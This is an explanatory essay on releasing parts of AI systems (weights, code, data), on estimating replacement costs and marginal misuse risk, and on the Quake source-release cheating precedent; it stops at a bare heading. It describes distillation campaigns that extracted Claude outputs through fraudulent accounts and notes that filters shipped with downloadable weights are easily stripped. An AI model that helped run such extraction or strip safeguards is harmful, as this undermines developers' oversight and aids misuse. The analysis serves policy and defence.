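# Releasing only part of an AI system, and what this does to misuse and oversight

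## The parts of an AI system and the ways to release some of them

In a partial release of an AI system, the developer publishes some parts and withholds others, or limits who can get them and when. Developers release most well-known AI systems this way. ChatGPT users can ask OpenAI's models questions but don't get a copy of the models. Anyone can download Meta's Llama models, but Meta has not published the text it trained them on. By choosing what to release, to whom and when, a developer decides how much outsiders can do with the system, whether helpful or harmful, and how much they can learn about it.

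Most of the systems in question are large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To make one, a developer gathers an enormous body of text and runs code that feeds it through a neural network, repeatedly adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The finished weights are a file that can be copied for almost nothing, and much of the argument about release comes from this difference in cost.

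### The components

With ordinary software, a person who wants to change a program needs its source code. An AI model has no single part that plays this role. Marda (2024), in *Technical Readout*, a summary of a workshop that Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held on openness, went through the parts one by one. Somewhat condensed, they are:

- Weights, together with the architecture (the layout of the network they belong to), let their holder run the model, study its insides and alter it by fine-tuning, which means further training on a small amount of new data.
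- Inference code runs the weights on an input. Free libraries already do much of this work, so for a model of standard design, withholding it protects little.
- Training code, with its settings, lets someone who has data and chips train another model by the same method. The code that cleans and filters the data belongs here too.
- Training data lets its holder inspect what the model learned from and, with the training code, retrain it. It usually comes in several sets: a mass of web text, smaller sets of worked examples, and records of which answers people preferred.
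- Intermediate checkpoints are copies of the weights saved during training. Researchers use them to trace when a behaviour appeared.
- Evaluation code and data let outsiders rerun the developer's tests. The exact prompts matter as well, since a change of spacing or punctuation can shift a score.
- Guardrails are the filters, hidden instructions and screening models around the main model. Outsiders who have them can look for holes in them. Those that run on the developer's servers do not travel with downloaded weights.
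- Documentation, such as a technical report or a "model card", runs nothing. It records the developer's claims, which a reader needs the other parts to verify.

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, sorted the parts of an AI system into three groups. The first is access to the model itself. The second helps with risk analysis and includes training data, evaluation results, and information about the workers who rated outputs. The third helps with replication and includes training code, configuration settings, and a paper describing the process. The groups overlap, because nobody can replicate a model exactly without all of its original training data, which is in the risk-analysis group. Solaiman also rated the replication components a high misuse risk because people can repurpose them, though how far that holds depends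 on who can afford a training run.

### From fully closed to fully open

The same paper sets out six levels of access:

1. Fully closed. Nobody outside the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists.
2. Gradual or staged. The developer widens access over time, as OpenAI did in 2019 with four sizes of its GPT-2 model.
3. Hosted. People use the model through a website or app on the developer's servers.
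4. Cloud or API access. Other people's programs can send requests to the model, and the developer may also let them fine-tune it remotely.
5. Downloadable. People can take the weights away, while the developer withholds other parts such as the training data.
6. Fully open. Every component is available to everyone.

Level two, staged release, fits the scale awkwardly because it describes a timetable, while the other five levels describe kinds of access. Bengio and colleagues use a later version of the scale that drops this level and adds two distinctions: whether customers can fine-tune the model through the API, and whether a release of weights, data and code comes with restrictions on use.

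The biggest change comes with the move from API access to download. Until then, the developer can watch for abuse, limit the number of requests and close accounts, but it can do none of this for people who run their own copy. Restricting downloads to approved people creates some barrier, but Solaiman judged this unreliable as a technical control because anyone who has the file can pass it on.

A published component is of little use to someone who cannot run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes release from access, and divides access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (skill, interfaces and tools) and utility (whether the system does what a given user needs, such as working in their language). The paper estimates hardware costs for two large open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Llama 3.1 405B needed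 at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, even at reduced numerical precision. At about $25,000 each, eight chips cost $200,000 before servers and electricity. DeepSeek v3 needed about $256,000 worth of chips. For most people, a closed model with a free chat page is far easier to use than either.

These costs keep out some misusers, but also many of the academics who might examine the model. A developer also cannot rely on the costs to last, because users can rent chips by the hour, other companies host open-weight models and sell access cheaply, and small models trained to imitate a large one can run on a personal computer.

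### What "open source" means for a model

Two standards set criteria for calling a release open source. One is the Open Source AI Definition from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software. People must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make that possible, the developer must publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. Anyone who calls only the weights open source must meet the same conditions.

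The developer does not have to publish all the training data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides the data into four classes. Developers must share data that they may legally reshare, say where to find data that is public or for sale, and describe in detail data that they cannot share, such as medical records. Critics had objected that anything short of the full data compromises reproducibility, transparency and security. The Initiative answered that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, and that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily need its original data. This is a fair point about modification but a weaker one about inspection, because nobody can find an example planted in the data by searching a description of it.

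The Model Openness Framework grades releases instead of passing or failing them. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, separated two properties that the word "open" runs together: completeness, or how many of 17 listed components the developer publishes, and openness, or whether each comes under a permissive licence. There are three classes:

- Class III, "Open Model", covers the architecture, final weights, a technical report, evaluation results and cards describing the model and data.
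- Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, inference and evaluation, and the evaluation data.
- Class I, "Open Science", adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, intermediate checkpoints and a full research paper.

A restrictive licence on any required component disqualifies the release from the class. The Open Source AI Definition's threshold for "open source" falls somewhere between Class II and Class I, because it requires data-preparation code and a full description of the data but not the data itself.

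Whether a model counts as open can depend on its licence. BigScience, a volunteer research community, built the language model BLOOM in public. Solaiman lists it as fully open, but White and colleagues call it only "source-available" because its licence restricts use. The Open Source Initiative thought BLOOM would probably meet its definition of open-source AI if the licence changed. The licence makes little difference to misuse, since a person willing to break the law gains the same capability either way, but it can determine whether a company builds on the model.

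Most models that people call open source lack more than an open licence. Volunteers who tested the Initiative's definition found that Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 met it, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) likewise names Llama and Google's Gemma as models whose developers claim they are open but release them without training data or details of method. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say that most frontier models known as open source are only open-weight, because their releases leave out the training pipeline and datasets. Z.ai, a Chinese company that itself publishes open models, co-wrote that document.

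Developers have several reasons to release a model's weights but not its training data and recipes. These are commercial secrets, and the right to train on a text often does not include the right to republish it. Some of the mislabelling comes from confusion, because open-source licences were designed for code and weights are closer to data. White and colleagues cite a count in which about 65 per cent of the models on Hugging Face had no licence.

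### Three kinds of reproducibility

*What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 papers and found eight separate concerns under that word. Three abilities matter for a decision about release: rerunning a reported test, retraining the same model, and reaching the same result independently. The paper uses "reproducibility" for a different team working with the original code and data, which covers both rerunning and retraining, and "replicability" for reaching the same result independently. Rerunning and retraining are worth distinguishing because their costs differ so much.

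Rerunning a test requires the same version of the model, the test questions and the scoring code. Publishing the weights fixes the version, whereas a hosted model can change or be withdrawn. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, cite a test of whether a number is prime, on which scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since retired both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat that part of the test. An outsider also cannot tell whether a hosted system's answer came from the model or from the filters and hidden instructions around it.

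Reproducing a model from scratch requires the training data in its original order, the code, the settings and a lot of computing power. Even then, the weights come out slightly different. Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum affects the result. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. Different chips add in different orders, and the differences build up over a training run.

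Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed this obstacle for one small model of 1.6 billion parameters. They fixed the order of every sum and every batch of data, saved checkpoints every 100 steps, and published fingerprints of the model's state along the way. An auditor can replay any single step on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit, and many auditors together could cover the whole run. Training cost about five times as much as it would have with ordinary optimised software, and the model performs worse than comparable ones because the team could afford far less training. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a more relaxed view from the US Software Engineering Institute, which treats the randomness as a set of well-understood engineering problems. With careful settings, training repeats on the same platform, and for large models the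 price of a second run is probably the bigger barrier.

Independent replication uses none of the original files, only a description good enough to work from. This kind of replication matters most to misusers, who want the capability and don't need identical weights. An examiner trying to rule out a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in training, does need them. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, so a roughly similar retrained model can't show whether the original has one.

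### Why publishing weights is final

A developer that keeps its weights private can still publish them later, but it cannot take them back once they are published. Hugging Face or GitHub can delete a model's page, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual misusers, but anyone who saved a copy still has it and can post it elsewhere. Flaws in published weights are also harder to fix, because a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it, whereas the host of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once.

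This asymmetry gives a developer in doubt a reason to wait. That reason is weaker when equally capable weights already circulate, because the release then carries less marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what existing models and tools make possible. Waiting also has drawbacks, chiefly the loss of research and outside checking in the meantime. And a closed model stays closed only while its security holds. Solaiman records that the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered it as a hosted service, before the planned release of the weights.

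### The main options compared

Three questions separate the options: what a misuser still lacks, what an outside examiner can check, and what outsiders can rebuild.

| What the developer publishes | What does the misuser lack? | What can the examiner check? | What can be rebuilt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code without weights | The trained model, and so the data and computing to make one | The method, but not how the finished model behaves | A similar model, by those who can pay for training |
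| Hosted or API access only | The weights, and freedom from filters, monitoring and bans | How the whole service behaved on a given date | Imitations trained on its outputs |
| A basic version, with a stronger one kept private | The stronger version's extra capability | The basic version; findings may not carry over | Variants of the basic version |
| Weights without data or training code | Little beyond hardware and skill | A fixed version's behaviour and internals, but not what went into it | Reported tests, if the test materials are public; fine-tuned variants |
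| Weights and training code without data | The original data, which misuse rarely requires | The above, plus the training method | A similar model trained on substitute data |
| Access in stages or for vetted users | Whatever the current stage withholds, unless it leaks | As much as the chosen examiners receive | Depends on the stage |
| Everything, for comparison | Hardware and skill | The data, the method and the model | A near-identical model; an exact one only with special arithmetic |

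## How to estimate what a withheld part costs to replace

The replacement cost of a withheld component is the money, skill and time an outsider needs to get the component, or a good enough substitute, by the easiest route. Withholding hinders a misuser only as long as this cost exceeds the misuser's means. For example, a gang with $100,000 cannot copy a private model if doing so would cost $50 million, but it has no need to if another company has posted an equally good model for download.

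### Five routes to a substitute

Someone who wants the abilities of a private model can try to:

- retrain it, by building a similar model from scratch, as outsiders did with OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019;
- distil it, by collecting a hosted model's answers and training another model on them;
- wait for a leak or theft, such as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023;
- use a rival's published model of similar ability;
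- persuade someone who has access to hand over the file or pass on requests.

The replacement cost is the cost of the cheapest of the five routes, so protection ends as soon as any one of them becomes affordable. A developer that guards its weights perfectly gains little if a rival publishes an equivalent next month. The developer can spend more on security and limit what its hosted service reveals, but it cannot stop rivals from publishing or chips from getting cheaper.

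A developer has to make the estimate separately for each kind of misuser it worries about, because withholding the same file can stop one and not another. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes potential misusers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field they want to misuse, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. A wealthy person with no technical help may be unable to retrain a model but able to download one, while a state programme could do either.

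The method works for components other than weights too. Withheld inference code, for instance, usually costs almost nothing to replace.

### What retraining costs

A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Parameters here are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it processes. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, then about another four operations per parameter to work out how to adjust the weights.

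Take a model of 10 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²³ operations

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of the theoretical maximum for an Nvidia H100. The job then takes 3 × 10⁸ chip-seconds, or about 83,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $167,000. A hundred rented chips would finish in five weeks.

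The $2 an hour is a round assumption, and a current quote would give a better estimate. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) used a cloud price of $1.80 an hour for the older A100 chip in February 2024. The total cost is proportional to the hourly price, so at $4 an hour the example would cost $333,000.

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates how many operations it took to train many well-known AI models. The table converts some of these estimates into costs using the same assumptions.

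| Model | Training operations | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 1.2 × 10²³ | 83,000 | $167,000 |
| Llama 2-70B (2023) | 8.1 × 10²³ | 560,000 | $1.1 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 million | $4.6 million |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 4 million | $8 million |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 46 million | $92 million |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 350 million | $690 million |

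Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, so the last two rows give only a sense of scale. The $4.6 million in the DeepSeek row is not far from the $5.6 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek published as the cost of training V3.

In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI call that published number misleading because it excludes the true cost of data that they say DeepSeek extracted from American models. The sum for the 10-billion-parameter model is also incomplete. It covers only one successful run, not collecting and cleaning 2 trillion tokens of text, the experiments and failed runs that come first, or the pay of people who know how to do all this. For an inexperienced team, these could easily cost more than the chips.

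Better training methods, however, lower the cost of retraining. Google's Gemma 2 9B, released in June 2024, eleven months after Llama 2-70B, took about half as much training computation but scores higher on Epoch AI's index of general capability (120 against 113). An estimate of retraining cost therefore goes out of date within a year or so, even if chip prices don't change.

Altering a model costs far less than making one. Fine-tuning the example model on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is about 4 chip-hours, or $8. The original training cost 20,000 times as much because it used 20,000 times as many tokens. A person who has the weights can afford many failed attempts at fine-tuning. This low cost is the main reason that withholding the weights affects misuse more than withholding any other part.

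### Copying a model through its hosted service

AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. An outsider can do the same to someone else's hosted model, without obtaining the weights, by sending it many prompts and training a new model on the answers.

The best-documented distillation attacks targeted Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which produces training examples for reasoning. Others had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that the grades could guide another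 model's training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Later counts are larger. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* covers a letter Anthropic sent to two US senators in June 2026. Anthropic told them that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab had used almost 25,000 accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* gives a later figure of 151 million for Alibaba. In September the three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, and said this had shortened the companies' development times and cut their costs.

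These are accusations, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in them and also uses them to argue for export controls on chips. The agencies' advisory dates DeepSeek's campaign to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models it lists as sources include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were not released until August and September 2025. The number of exchanges also measures effort, not how much the resulting model improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) similarly notes that the disclosures do not quantify the role of distillation in China's wider AI sector. The claim that large-scale distillation takes place seems well supported, but it is much less clear how much of the Chinese companies' progress distillation explains.

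The low cost may explain why they would do this. If each exchange returns 1,000 tokens and the service charges $15 per million output tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would cost roughly $2,250 and MiniMax's 13 million about $195,000. Training the 10-billion-parameter model on those answers would add about $13 in the first case and $1,100 in the second. The real bills would differ because prompts also cost money and, according to the agencies, distillers save by sharing premium subscriptions bought in bulk. I have also assumed that the distiller already has a capable model to train. Anyone who can't build one would have to download an open-weight model first, so for them the cheap version of this route combines two of the five.

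Distillation is also hard for a criminal to use because the hosted service filters the distiller's prompts like anyone else's, which makes it difficult to collect a training set of answers that the service refuses to give. Misuse is more likely to happen indirectly, when a company copies general skills such as coding and reasoning and publishes the resulting weights, which other people then fine-tune for their own purposes. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot AI extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whose weights it has published. Anthropic warns that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

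Developers can make distillation more expensive. Anthropic looks for many accounts sending near-identical prompts and has tightened its checks on educational and research accounts, which fraudsters often exploited. The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This could give outside examiners wrong results without their knowing, because they also send many repetitive prompts. Bans have limited effect, since resellers can replace banned accounts. Anthropic found one reseller network that did this while running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

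### Leaks, thefts and insiders

Once one person has taken the risk of stealing or sharing a model file, others can download it for free. A developer therefore has to estimate the probability of a leak instead of a price. If the chance of a leak were, for illustration, 2 per cent a month, the chance of at least one within a year would be 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 per cent, and within two years about 38 per cent. No developer can know its own figure with much confidence, but it presumably rises with the number of employees, contractors and partner companies that hold a copy.

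Persuading someone with access can mean bribing an employee for the weights, which is risky for both sides, but paying a reseller for use of the model is easier. The agencies describe a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that forward requests to American models and get around the companies' regional restrictions. Their customers can use a model without having its weights. The developer's filters still apply, but the developer may not know who these customers are, which makes banning them much harder.

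### How long until a rival publishes an equivalent

For many withheld models, the cheapest way to get a replacement is to wait until someone else publishes one that is just as good. Several groups measure how long this takes by identifying the best open-weight model and finding when a closed model first performed as well.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figure, using a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. This lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November. Of the earlier releases,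 Llama 3.1 405B started 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 started 130 days behind.

Other methods give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, counting an open model as caught up once the closed model was no longer significantly better. The average rises to six months if the open model must score higher. The choice of test makes an even bigger difference. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 and found it about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own tests, some of them unpublished. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. One plausible explanation, from Epoch AI, is that developers of open models tune them harder for public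 benchmarks.

General scores are also a poor guide to any particular kind of misuse. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open models on cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the better one, GLM-5.2 (June 2026), trailed closed models by 4 months on short tasks and by just under 7 months on long simulated attacks. AISI's internal tests had put the gap at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reported a similar lag for the newer GLM-5.3.

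For a model at the closed frontier, three to eight months is a reasonable planning range for how long it takes attackers to get similar abilities without the safeguards. For a model that only matches what the best closed model could do two months ago, the delay is about two months shorter. AISI describes this delay as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the strongest closed models can fix weaknesses. The delay is useful only if defenders use it to do so.

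The 10-billion-parameter model has no such interval. Its training computation is close to that of Llama 2-13B, which scores 105 on Epoch AI's index. Gemma 2 9B, which anyone can download, scores 120. Unless the withheld model has some unusual speciality, a misuser would use Gemma, so the $167,000 cost of retraining the withheld model is irrelevant.

The hardware needed to run a strong model offers some protection after the model is published, but not for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card perform as well as the best AI did a year or less earlier.

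All these lags were measured on past models. Closed developers may have stronger unreleased models, which would make the true gap wider than the measured one. AISI also cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed in April 2026. This route also depends on rivals continuing to publish, and their decisions to publish depend partly on what other developers do.

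### Marginal risk

A developer can use replacement cost to work out who would gain an ability from a release. Suppose an ability costs $167,000 to obtain today and would cost $1,000 after a release. People with less than $1,000 still couldn't get it, and people with more than $167,000 already can. The release would make a difference for those in between. How much harm they would then do is a question about marginal risk.

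Kapoor and colleagues measure the marginal risk of open models against closed models or existing technology such as web search, and set out six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those defences.
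5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, though not necessarily wrong. For example, an experiment showing that a model gives accurate information about a dangerous virus does not establish marginal risk if people can find the same information with a web search.

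They reached different conclusions in their two worked cases. For sexual images of real people made without consent, they found considerable marginal risk. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but open image models run on a laptop or phone and let people without any skill make them of a specific person. For automated discovery of software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low because attackers already had similar tools and defenders could use the models too. They also knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models to find flaws this way.

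That second judgement dates from February 2024 and needs redoing. In an experiment that Epoch AI published in October 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. This undercuts one assumption behind that judgement, that defenders would keep the better tools and have time to use them. It doesn't prove that marginal risk is now high, since closed models can do such things too.

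The result also depends on what the release is compared with. Almost any capable model adds risk compared with a world with no AI. Compared with a hosted version of the same model, the added risk depends on how well the host's safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that they work well. They also acknowledge that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot account for kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of.

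The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises a more serious problem, which is that small increases in risk can add up across releases. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk of some harm by 5 per cent over what was available just before, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but together they have raised the risk by 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A rule that permits any small increase does not limit the total, because the baseline rises with each release.

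A developer might argue that its own restraint would change little because a rival will soon release a similar model anyway. With a measured lag of a few months, that is often true of a single decision. It is less persuasive as a policy for everyone, since each developer could cite the previous release to justify its own. A partial remedy is to report two comparisons, one with what is available on the day of release and one with what was available on a fixed earlier date. The first indicates what this developer's decision would change. The second indicates how far the whole field has moved and whether defences have kept up, but not which developer should have stopped.

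## Publishing code without weights, and the precedent of game engines

A developer that wants to share its work but keep control of its model can publish the code and withhold the weights. More than twenty years ago, game companies did something similar when they published the code that runs their games but not the artwork. The good and bad effects of those releases are now fairly clear.

### What id Software published and what it kept

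The best-known releases came from id Software, the American company behind the shooting games Doom (1993) and Quake (1996). Each game consists of an engine and data. The engine is the program that draws the scene, moves the monsters and exchanges messages with other players' computers. The data are the levels, pictures and sounds, which the engine reads from separate files. In December 1997 id published the source code of Doom's engine. Quake's followed in December 1999, Quake II's in 2001 and Quake III's in August 2005. The levels, textures and sounds of the Quake games stayed under their original licences, according to the fan wiki Fandom, and Doom's data also stayed proprietary.

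id lost little money by releasing the code. Sales of the first Quake had fallen to almost nothing by then, according to openlife.cc's *Freed III*, a book chapter on formerly closed programs, and id kept the code of its newer games private. Even so, John Carmack, id's lead programmer, wrote that it took a lot of trouble to convince business-minded people that the release wasn't stupid.

An owner of the game could compile the engine for a new machine, copy the data files across and play. Someone without a copy could read and reuse the code, and run it with the data from id's free demos, but had to buy the full game to play all of it. In a 1999 email that Debian, a Linux distribution, keeps in its copyright records, Carmack confirmed that anyone could redistribute the data from Doom's free first episode but none of Quake's.

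Volunteers did most of the later work on the engines. DoomWiki's *Doom source code* explains that id could not publish the DOS version of Doom because it contained another developer's sound library, so id published the Linux version instead. A port back to DOS appeared the same day, so replacing the library evidently took almost no work. Later versions such as Boom and ZDoom greatly extended what level makers could do.

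The licence also affected what volunteers could do. Doom's first licence ruled out commercial use. In October 1999 Carmack agreed to release the code under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which allows people to sell modified versions but requires them to give the source code to anyone who receives the program. id released Quake's code under the GPL from the start, because some teams that had modified its earlier games kept their changes secret and then lost them.

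Replacing the data took much longer. Volunteers on the Freedoom project make free levels, graphics and sounds for the Doom engine. Freedoom's *A free FPS action game* says the project aims to make a complete free game that can also run the thousands of levels fans have made for the original. DoomWiki's history of *Freedoom* dates the idea to a forum thread in 2001 and the first release to April 2003. Version 0.13.0 came out in January 2024, but the project had not yet reached version 1.0, which would mark a complete and checked set. The game is already playable, and other developers have used its artwork in their own games, some of them commercial. The volunteers also had to check where contributions came from. When they found music and sounds copied from another game, Duke Nukem 3D, they removed everything the contributor had submitted, in case the rest was stolen too.

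Someone who only wanted to play Doom could get the withheld data by buying a second-hand copy of the game. But volunteers spent two decades creating replacement data so that people could legally share a complete game.

### The cheating that followed the Quake release

Quake's source code came out a few days before Christmas 1999, and by Christmas Day players were complaining about cheats. In *plan File Tracker*, a copy of his public work log, Carmack (1999) acknowledged that the release was allowing cheating in existing games.

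In an online game of Quake, each player runs a client, a program that displays the game and sends the player's commands to a server. The server keeps the official record of everyone's health and ammunition, so players can't give themselves endless ammunition by altering their clients. In posts collected in the *John Carmack Archive* (Carmack, 2008), Carmack explained that cheats instead gave players information they shouldn't have or skill they lacked.

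To save time, the server sent each client the positions of all the opponents who might come into view before the next update, including some still hidden behind corners. An unaltered client did not draw them until they were visible, but an altered one could show them at once, giving the player extra information. Players got extra skill from "aim-bots", programs that aimed and fired with very high accuracy while the player steered through the level. Carmack considered these the worst cheats and thought they ruined the game for most people.

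Cheaters did not need the source code for any of this. Some had already patched the compiled game, and others could run a program between client and server that read the messages passing through. The marginal risk of the release was that it made this existing kind of cheating much easier. Carmack reasoned that many people will cheat if they only have to edit a file and recompile it, and fewer will if they must first work through network recordings and disassembled code. He called this a real disadvantage of open-source games.

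It is hard to say how much damage this did, because the evidence is complaints rather than figures. On Slashdot (1999), a technology news site, one player wrote that the release had completely destroyed the culture around the first Quake. In August 2005, a post in KCLUG's *Open Source 3D Games*, a mailing-list thread, reported fears that publishing Quake III's code would destroy that game's community in the same way. id published the code three days later.

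Carmack's remedy was a pair of closed-source programs, one for the client and one for the server. They would compute a fingerprint of the game program, check it against the versions that the server's operator allowed, and exchange encrypted messages before the game could start. This check could not be part of the published code, because an altered client could then send the fingerprint of an allowed version. The GPL also forbids anyone to distribute a version with a closed-source part. In February 2000 Carmack had to enforce the licence against a programmer working on a "secure" Quake. He had some sympathy for him, but pointed out that a separate loader would legally give the same protection, though with more hassle.

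He did not expect any of this to stop every cheat. A determined programmer could still intercept the signals to the screen and from the mouse, and write an aim-bot that worked from the picture alone.

### Raymond's essay and the replies to it

The cheating was awkward for Eric Raymond, a leading advocate of open-source software, who had spent two years arguing that open programs are more secure because experts can examine them. In *The Case of the Quake Cheats*, Raymond (1999) replied that the release had exposed an existing weakness in Quake. To make the game faster, the designers had sent hidden positions to the client and trusted it not to reveal them. A secure design would have sent the client only what the player was entitled to see. Raymond argued that if Quake had been open from the beginning, its designers could never have considered this shortcut, because they would have known that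 everyone could see it.

Raymond was right about the weakness, which a cheater could exploit with a program that read the network traffic, even if the client's code was secret. His claim about what an open design would have changed is less convincing. Carmack, who read the essay in draft, told him that the server could send only what the player could see if the connection was steady and the delay was below 100 milliseconds, but that this "just plain wouldn't work" over the modems of the time, which had delays of 200 to 400 milliseconds. Opponents would have blinked in and out of view as the player turned. When Slashdot reposted the essay as *ESR on Quake 1 Open Source Troubles*, several readers also objected that an open-source team would have faced the same slow modems and made the same choice.

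On aim-bots, Raymond conceded that Carmack's closed launcher might be a good idea for a game of fast reflexes, but he thought the problem hardly arose anywhere else. One Slashdot reader answered that aim-bots were the main problem, that Raymond had in effect admitted he couldn't solve it, and that open source had made it far worse. The server could look for inhumanly quick reactions, but Carmack expected an arms race that would end with the best human players flagged as bots.

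openlife.cc later concluded that Raymond was wrong, but that the problem is specific to games, because elsewhere nobody objects to people using a computer to do better, for example to find the cheapest item on eBay. This seems too sweeping, since ticket sellers and examination boards also care whether they are dealing with a person or a program.

Carmack and Raymond did agree that users can bypass a check that runs on a machine they control. The same applies to AI, where a user can remove a filter shipped with downloadable weights as easily as a Quake player could edit the client. Safeguards in a hosted service are more like the server's record of ammunition, which a player can't tamper with. But the cheaters had a complete working game, so their case is a closer precedent for publishing weights than for publishing code without them.

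### Why weights are not like artwork

id's division of Doom looks like publishing an AI system's code without its weights, since in both cases the program is public and a large data file isn't. But anyone who had bought Doom already had the data file. Publishing the code gave millions of owners the one part they lacked. When a developer publishes a model's code and keeps the weights on its own servers, no outsider has the other part, and no shop sells it.

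Game data and weights also do different jobs. Doom's engine contains the rules of the game and will run any levels and pictures in the right format, including a beginner's. The code that runs a language model contains almost none of the model's abilities. For a standard design, it fits in several hundred lines, and with random weights it produces gibberish. Abilities such as translating a letter or finding a software flaw are in the weights, so if the weights correspond to any part of a game, it is the engine rather than the data.

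Volunteers also could not replace the weights piece by piece, as Freedoom's contributors replaced Doom's artwork and music. Each new monster or tune was useful straight away. Volunteers cannot divide up a model's weights and write them by hand, because the weights come from a training run that someone has to pay for.

The means of protection also differ. Copyright was the main barrier around Doom's data, and it kept Linux distributors and honest hobbyists from passing the files on, but it did not stop anyone from copying a disk. A developer that withholds weights relies on outsiders not having the file at all. The games offer no evidence on whether withholding a component can stop a determined misuser, because id never tried to stop one that way.

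Publishing code without weights therefore withholds far more than publishing a game engine without its artwork. How long this protection lasts depends mainly on whether outsiders can get the training data, whether they can afford the training run, and whether somebody else's published weights will work with the same method. Outsiders retrained GPT-2 within months in 2019. In two later cases, the developers at first published only a description of their method, not the code.

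### AlphaFold 3

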